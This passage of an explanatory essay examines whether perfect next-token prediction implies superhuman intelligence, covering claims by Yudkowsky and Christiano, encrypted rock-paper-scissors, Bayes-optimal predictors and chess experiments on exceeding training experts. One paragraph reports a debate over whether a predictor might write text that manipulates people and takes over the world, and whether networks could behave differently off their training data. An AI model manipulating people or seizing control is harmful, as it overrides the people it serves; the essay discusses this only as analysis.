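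Another commenter suggested that Kulveit and Yudkowsky were discussing different places on the same curve. Kulveit was discussing the minimum of the loss, while Yudkowsky's examples concerned its slope at human level. On this reading, claim A requires only that some predictor has a lower loss than a human-level one, and that better inference accounts for part of the difference. Claim A doesn't mention a perfect predictor, so it doesn't depend on what "perfect" means. Kulveit's point about scarce resources doesn't count against claim A either, but it is a serious problem for inferring claim C from claim A.

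### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky about the limit of perfect prediction. He expected a predictor at that limit to be much smarter than a human, and called a perfect loss "obviously much harder than being a human". But GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit, so he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was not very informative about GPT-4. He compared this with evolution, where nearly perfect genetic fitness is probably even harder to achieve than a nearly perfect log loss, yet nobody measures people's abilities by that difficulty.

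When someone asked why the difficulty of the task shouldn't matter, Christiano described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, whose security depends on factoring being hard. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random wins a third of the time. If training produces a player that does no better, the result isn't impressive, however hard perfect play is.

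The same game can be scored by log loss. A predictor that ignores the message gives each of the three moves a probability of 1/3 and loses 1.58 bits, while a predictor that breaks the encryption loses nothing. If the encryption is secure, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than 1.58 bits. Even a player who won 34 percent of games in the long run would have found a weakness in the encryption. (The encryption has to add random padding to each message. Otherwise the player could encrypt all three moves with the public key and see which one matches.)

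So better play earns a reward at every level up to perfection, and a perfect player could break RSA, but no feasible training would produce one. The analogues of claims A and B are therefore true of this game, and the analogue of claim C is false.

Most text offers more intermediate rewards than this. For example, if Tycho Brahe's journal records the position of Mars along the zodiac to the nearest sixtieth of a degree, a predictor that uses no information about planets has 21,600 values to choose from and loses 14.4 bits. One that adds the planet's recent motion to its last position might narrow them down to 64 values, for a loss of 6 bits, and one that uses the shape of the orbits might get to four values and 2 bits. Each improvement in the theory lowers the loss, so training can reward it. The murder mystery may fall between the journal and the game, as the experiment with hidden bits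 did. Networks in that experiment learned the inference, but each further missing bit greatly increased the computation required.

Brahe's journal is also a better example than the prime factors because the laws of planetary motion, though hard to discover, take little computation to apply. Factoring a large number takes an enormous calculation each time, even with the best published method. A limit on running time can therefore prevent a predictor from finding the factors without preventing it from predicting the orbits.

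### The premises under each sense of "perfect"

The pseudonymous writer Janus goes further than claim A in the essay *Simulators*, which a commenter quotes on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Janus argues that the limit on what a predictor can learn from a data set is "the conditional structure of the universe" implied by the data as a whole, rather than the ability of the most capable writer in it. Text includes measurements, log files and games between chess programs. A person may have posted those games, but predicting the moves well requires chess skill at the programs' level. If a perfect predictor has to model everything that leaves traces in text, it will have to model far more than any writer knows.

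This is claim B, and it rests on the four-step argument that opened the discussion of perfect prediction. Premise 1 is that some text depends on facts or computations that no human could work out from what comes before. The argument needs examples in which the earlier text contains more than people can get out of it, and only some of the usual examples clearly meet that requirement. In the list of products and primes, the earlier text determines the answer, and people fail only because the calculation is too long. For the ammonia level in the hospital report, however, a good doctor's forecast might already be the best the text allows.

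The table shows what a perfect predictor in each sense would do with three of the examples. The column for the best computable predictor assumes that some program can calculate the true distribution.

| Next item in the text | Omniscient | Bayes-optimal | Best computable | Compute-limited optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's ammonia level | Knows the laboratory's result | Gives the best forecast that the report supports | Gives the same forecast after a calculation of any length | Gives a forecast at most as good on average |
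| The factors of a product of two 500-digit primes | Knows which primes the writer chose | Gives the correct factors | Gives the correct factors, if necessary by trying every divisor | Finds the factors only if some method is fast enough |
| Brahe's next position for Mars | Knows what he is about to write | Gives the best forecast that the earlier entries support | Gives the same forecast | Probably comes close, since the laws are cheap to apply |

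Premise 2, that a lower loss on such text requires the ability to work out the answer, fails for the omniscient predictor because it already has the laboratory's result. It would surpass humans in knowledge, but only because we stipulated that it knows everything. Yudkowsky's "mongo" example moves toward this sense, because the mind in it may use the person's whole social media history as well as the words so far.

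The Bayes-optimal predictor suits the argument much better. It has no excess loss in any context that can occur, so its forecast in each one is at least as good on average as that of any person or team with only the same text. This holds for predicting court verdicts and experimental results as well as prime factors. It holds for factors only if lists of products of large primes have a positive probability, which is a safe assumption because the internet surely contains worked examples of RSA key generation.

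Even so, claim B depends on what "true probability" means for text. The claim fails if true probabilities are corpus frequencies, because a predictor can match those by memorising. It also fails if they are degrees of belief, because even an ignorant predictor is then perfect by its own standard. The argument needs probabilities over a population of texts that includes many nobody has written yet, so that the predictor has to deal with new products and new patients.

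The Bayes-optimal predictor also can't distinguish between two theories of the world that lead to exactly the same texts, so it has to divide its probability between them. A scientist might design an experiment to find out which is right, but the predictor has only the text it receives.

All of this also applies to the best computable predictor if a program can calculate the true distribution. That predictor may find its forecasts through an extremely long search, which some people would hesitate to call intelligence even if the forecasts are right.

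For the compute-limited optimum, premise 3 is still true by definition, since it has the lowest loss within its limit, but this no longer guarantees superhuman ability. If some program within the limit predicts as well as people do, then the optimum's average loss is no higher than theirs. It could still do worse than a specialist on proofs if it made up the difference elsewhere, such as on sports reports. And if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, there are possible sources of text that no efficient program can predict nearly as well as a program with unlimited time could. Whether the compute-limited optimum is superhumanly intelligent therefore depends on how much compute the limit allows and on which kinds of text it predicts better than people do.

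### A lookup table with perfect predictions

Whether a predictor is Bayes-optimal depends only on the probabilities it gives, however it gets them. An imaginary table that listed every possible beginning of a document with the true probabilities for the next token would have zero excess loss but do no reasoning. If intelligence requires reasoning, then perfect prediction doesn't guarantee intelligence, and claim B is false by definition.

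Part of this disagreement is about words. Someone who owned the table could look up the factors of any product in it and read other people's encrypted messages. Premise 2 is about an ability, and the table has that ability in the sense that someone could use it this way. Predictions about what a system could be used for don't depend on whether its answers come from reasoning or storage.

The other reply is that nobody could build the table, which would need more than $10^{990}$ entries to cover every product of two 500-digit primes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on networks trained on written records of chess games, notes that there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. After about 15 moves, a game is very likely new to every player in the data. A network that keeps predicting sensibly from there can't be looking positions up.

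A limit on size therefore supports the argument better than a limit on time, since a fast program with unlimited storage could still use the table. The limit doesn't have to be severe to favor rules over stored entries. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this for questions that chain two facts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder. If there are 10,000 people, places and companies, each with 20 recorded relations to others, there are 200,000 single facts but 4 million possible two-step questions and 80 million three-step ones. A predictor that stores the single facts and learns to combine them needs a small fraction of the space required to store every answer. It can also answer a question when one expert knew the first fact and another knew the second, but nobody in the data knew both.

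This is evidence against the lookup table, but it doesn't show that what replaces the table is superhuman, because people easily combine two facts once they have both. The table also remains a fair objection to any argument from the Bayes-optimal predictor to a claim about thinking, because the definition of that predictor doesn't limit its size.

### When a superhuman predictor writes ordinary text

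If we generate text by sampling each token from a Bayes-optimal predictor's probabilities, the resulting documents have the same distribution as human text. They are as clever as human documents on average, and they contain the same errors. If we ask for the solution to a famous unsolved problem, the most likely continuation is what people write after such a request, perhaps a remark that nobody has solved it. Even if the predictor could compute the solution, giving it a high probability would be a prediction error.

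A sceptical commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* used this point to dispute that a perfect predictor would be dangerous. The commenter argued that text that manipulated people and took over the world would be an error too, since no source in the data would have written it. Someone replied that this assumes training produces a system that does what its designers intended. The commenter answered that the argument about perfect predictors already assumes a system that does this extremely well. The commenter is right by definition about the Bayes-optimal predictor, but the reply has more force for real networks, which could predict the training text well and behave differently elsewhere.

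Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the point. In their set-up, $k$ experts answer the same questions, each equally often, and every answer earns a reward. A perfect predictor of the data gives each answer its average probability over the experts. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

A perfect predictor that answers by sampling never beats the best expert in its data, because its expected score is an average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

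A perfect predictor can beat the best expert if we change how we use its probabilities. Suppose that all the players in a data set find the best move 40 percent of the time and pick each of six bad moves 10 percent of the time. Sampling from the predictor gives the best move 40 percent of the time. Always taking its most likely move gives the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are split among six moves. Sampling at a low "temperature", which exaggerates the differences between probabilities, has nearly the same effect.

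Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a very low temperature, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not exceed its players, apparently because their play was less varied. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that the network was averaging away occasional blunders. A rating of 1500 is still an ordinary amateur's, so the experiment supports the claim that a network can outperform its sources, but not claim B.

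Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with facts. They made up facts about fictional entities and simulated 100 experts who each knew a fifth of them and were wrong in different ways about the rest. A network trained on the experts' writing got over 80 percent of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer, but it was about as accurate as a single expert when it sampled answers in the ordinary way.

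The formula above also assumes that all experts write equally often on every subject, but lawyers write most of the text about law. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 95 percent of the time and about cryptography 50 percent of the time, a cryptographer is the reverse, and each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field. Tested equally on both subjects, each person scores 72.5 percent. A perfect predictor that samples its answers scores 90.5 percent, because a question about law makes it likely that a lawyer is answering. The predictor outscores both people overall, but not the lawyer on law or the cryptographer on cryptography.

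### Where sampled text does show the ability

Ordinary text can contain answers that its writer could not have worked out. If a document begins with a product of two large primes from a list of this kind, the true continuation gives the correct factors, and a Bayes-optimal predictor that samples will write them. Given Brahe's journal up to last night, the predictor will write a position for Mars tonight that is about as accurate as the earlier entries allow. In these cases, the writer copied the answer from somewhere, so a good imitation of the text has to contain it.

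The bat farmer example from AGI Friday shows the difference within one subject. A perfect predictor of the doctors' notes will predict the fever, which they recorded correctly. But if the notes also give a cause for the disease, it will predict the doctors' mistaken guess. Its output therefore reveals the information it has about the disease where the doctors reported observations, but not where they gave opinions.

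People can try to draw out a predictor's hidden ability by choosing a suitable prompt. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a user called titotal argued that a future GPT trained on all human chess games, but no computer games, would learn to play like a human and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome first. A good enough predictor could therefore play better than humans after a heading that announces a win for its side.

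By Bayes' rule, the heading multiplies the probability of each move by the chance of winning after it. Suppose that White plays a brilliant move 10 percent of the time and an ordinary one 90 percent of the time, and wins 80 percent of games after the brilliant move and 40 percent after the ordinary one. Given a heading that says White won, the brilliant move has a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.18.$$

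This is better than 10 percent, but still far from superhuman chess. Suppose we use a more demanding heading, such as one stating that White beat the world's best chess program, and the chance of this is one in 1,000 after the brilliant move and one in 100,000 after the ordinary one. The probability of the brilliant move then rises to 92 percent.

However, such a heading is extremely rare above a real human game, and a game that appears under one may well be invented. The Bayes-optimal predictor would account for this and might write an invented game. Training gives a compute-limited predictor almost no incentive to learn what follows such a heading, because mistakes there add almost nothing to its average loss. Shlomi's method is therefore less reliable for predictors that people can build than for the ideal one.

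### People and models at the same game

Claim A concerns what happens above the human level of prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured that level by having people and models guess the next token in text from the same collection of web pages. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and saw the correct token after each one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every person. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 percent.

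Guessing the most likely token differs from giving good probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's log loss. Because no one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens at a time, they showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely the first was to be real. They combined the answers with the small model's probabilities to estimate this loss, which was higher than the loss of the smallest version of GPT-2.

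This second result is less reliable because the scoring rule confused some players, they could choose only among eleven probabilities, and people are generally bad at giving calibrated estimates. Unfamiliar tokens may have made both games harder for them. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in correct guesses narrowed considerably, although the models still did better.

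These models were not superhuman in general, and people wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and account for features of style that no reader would care about. Predicting some tokens also requires more knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point, and adds that a model can be better than people at predicting tokens and still be poor at planning.

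The comparison establishes the simplest part of claim A, that even a small network can achieve a lower loss than humans. It also shows that a superhuman loss does not imply superhuman intelligence, since the models had the first without the second. Defending claim B therefore requires arguing that *perfect* prediction takes abilities that beating people does not. This is reasonable for the Bayes-optimal predictor, which uses all the information in the text. For a compute-limited optimum, someone would have to show which abilities the next reduction in loss requires.

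### Whether the remaining loss is trivia

Log loss counts every token equally. A commenter called Ward A gave the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. A person testing a model's knowledge would check whether it predicts "Kenya", but in training, predicting "capital" after "the" or "rainy" after "It was a" matters just as much. Ward A concluded that tests built around human interests underestimate what models have learned. But the same fact supports an objection to claim C: a model could keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning names, habits of style and the layout of web pages, without reasoning any better.

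Suppose a network has room to store a large set of facts about minor celebrities or to learn a kind of reasoning, but not both. The facts would lower the loss by 0.01 bits per token on average. The reasoning would save 5 bits on one token in 10,000, which averages 0.0005 bits per token. The facts help twenty times as much, so a compute-limited optimum would store them. Kulveit's remark about scarce resources applies to this case.

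The objection doesn't apply to the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has both the facts and the reasoning. It also weakens as the limit on size rises, because a bigger network can store the facts about celebrities and still have room for the reasoning. The calculation would come out differently for widely useful reasoning skills, such as keeping track of who knows what in a story or combining two facts, because each takes up space once and helps on millions of pages. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect an AI to surpass people in roughly this way, by learning general patterns of thought and carrying them out faster and with fewer errors.

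To settle the matter, someone would have to divide a good model's excess loss into the part that better reasoning would remove and the part that more knowledge would remove. Nobody can yet do this for ordinary text, where even the total excess loss is unknown. Experiments in which models reason before predicting suggest that reasoning accounts for some of the loss, most clearly in mathematics, but they don't show that it accounts for most of the remaining excess loss.

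### From the optimum to a trained network

Even if the compute-limited optimum is superhumanly intelligent, claim C needs training to come close to it. The sceptical commenter in the 2023 discussion saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network could get anywhere near perfect prediction, especially with a realistic size and amount of data. On this view, the power of a perfect predictor has no bearing on whether a plausible one is dangerous, and anyone who thinks it does bears the burden of proof. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the post never predicted near-perfect models, but rebutted the claim that imitation *cannot* lead to superintelligence, and that a system could be dangerous without being able to reverse encryption. Both are right, since the defender has refuted one argument against claim C but, as the sceptic noticed, has not given an argument for it.

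Yudkowsky and Soares likewise separate the question of whether present networks, training methods and data are enough from the question of whether predicting humans could in principle lead to superhuman intelligence. They also mention studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, although a small program could have done so with little computation. Such failures suggest that training can miss an efficient solution, though not that it always will.

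Small imperfections also matter more in generating text than in predicting it. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model's own errors take it further and further from human text. In the commenter's example, ChatGPT analyses a chess game, wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, and then continues as if that were true. A Bayes-optimal predictor would avoid this problem because its documents have the right distribution at any length. But a model with an excess loss of just 0.01 bits per token accumulates 100 bits of excess loss over 10,000 tokens, which is easily enough to allow its documents to go wrong. Other commenters replied that people also make and correct mistakes as they work, and that a model could learn to do the same.

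Christiano raised a different possibility, that part of a model's useful ability comes from copying steps of reasoning that people wrote down. This would be so if a model gave better answers about how a news story will turn out when asked to predict what a person would write while thinking it through step by step than when asked to predict the outcome directly. He expected the step-by-step approach to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work. In the limit, a predictor would be smart enough to have almost no use for the copied steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the properties of a perfect predictor don't settle how the models that transform it will think.

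The performance of recent systems can't settle claim C for prediction alone either. In July 2026, AGI Friday judged that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more programming done than a full-time junior developer. But today's chatbots also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Astral Codex Ten notes. For a similar reason, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already called the question of a model trained *only* to predict human text "academic in 2024".
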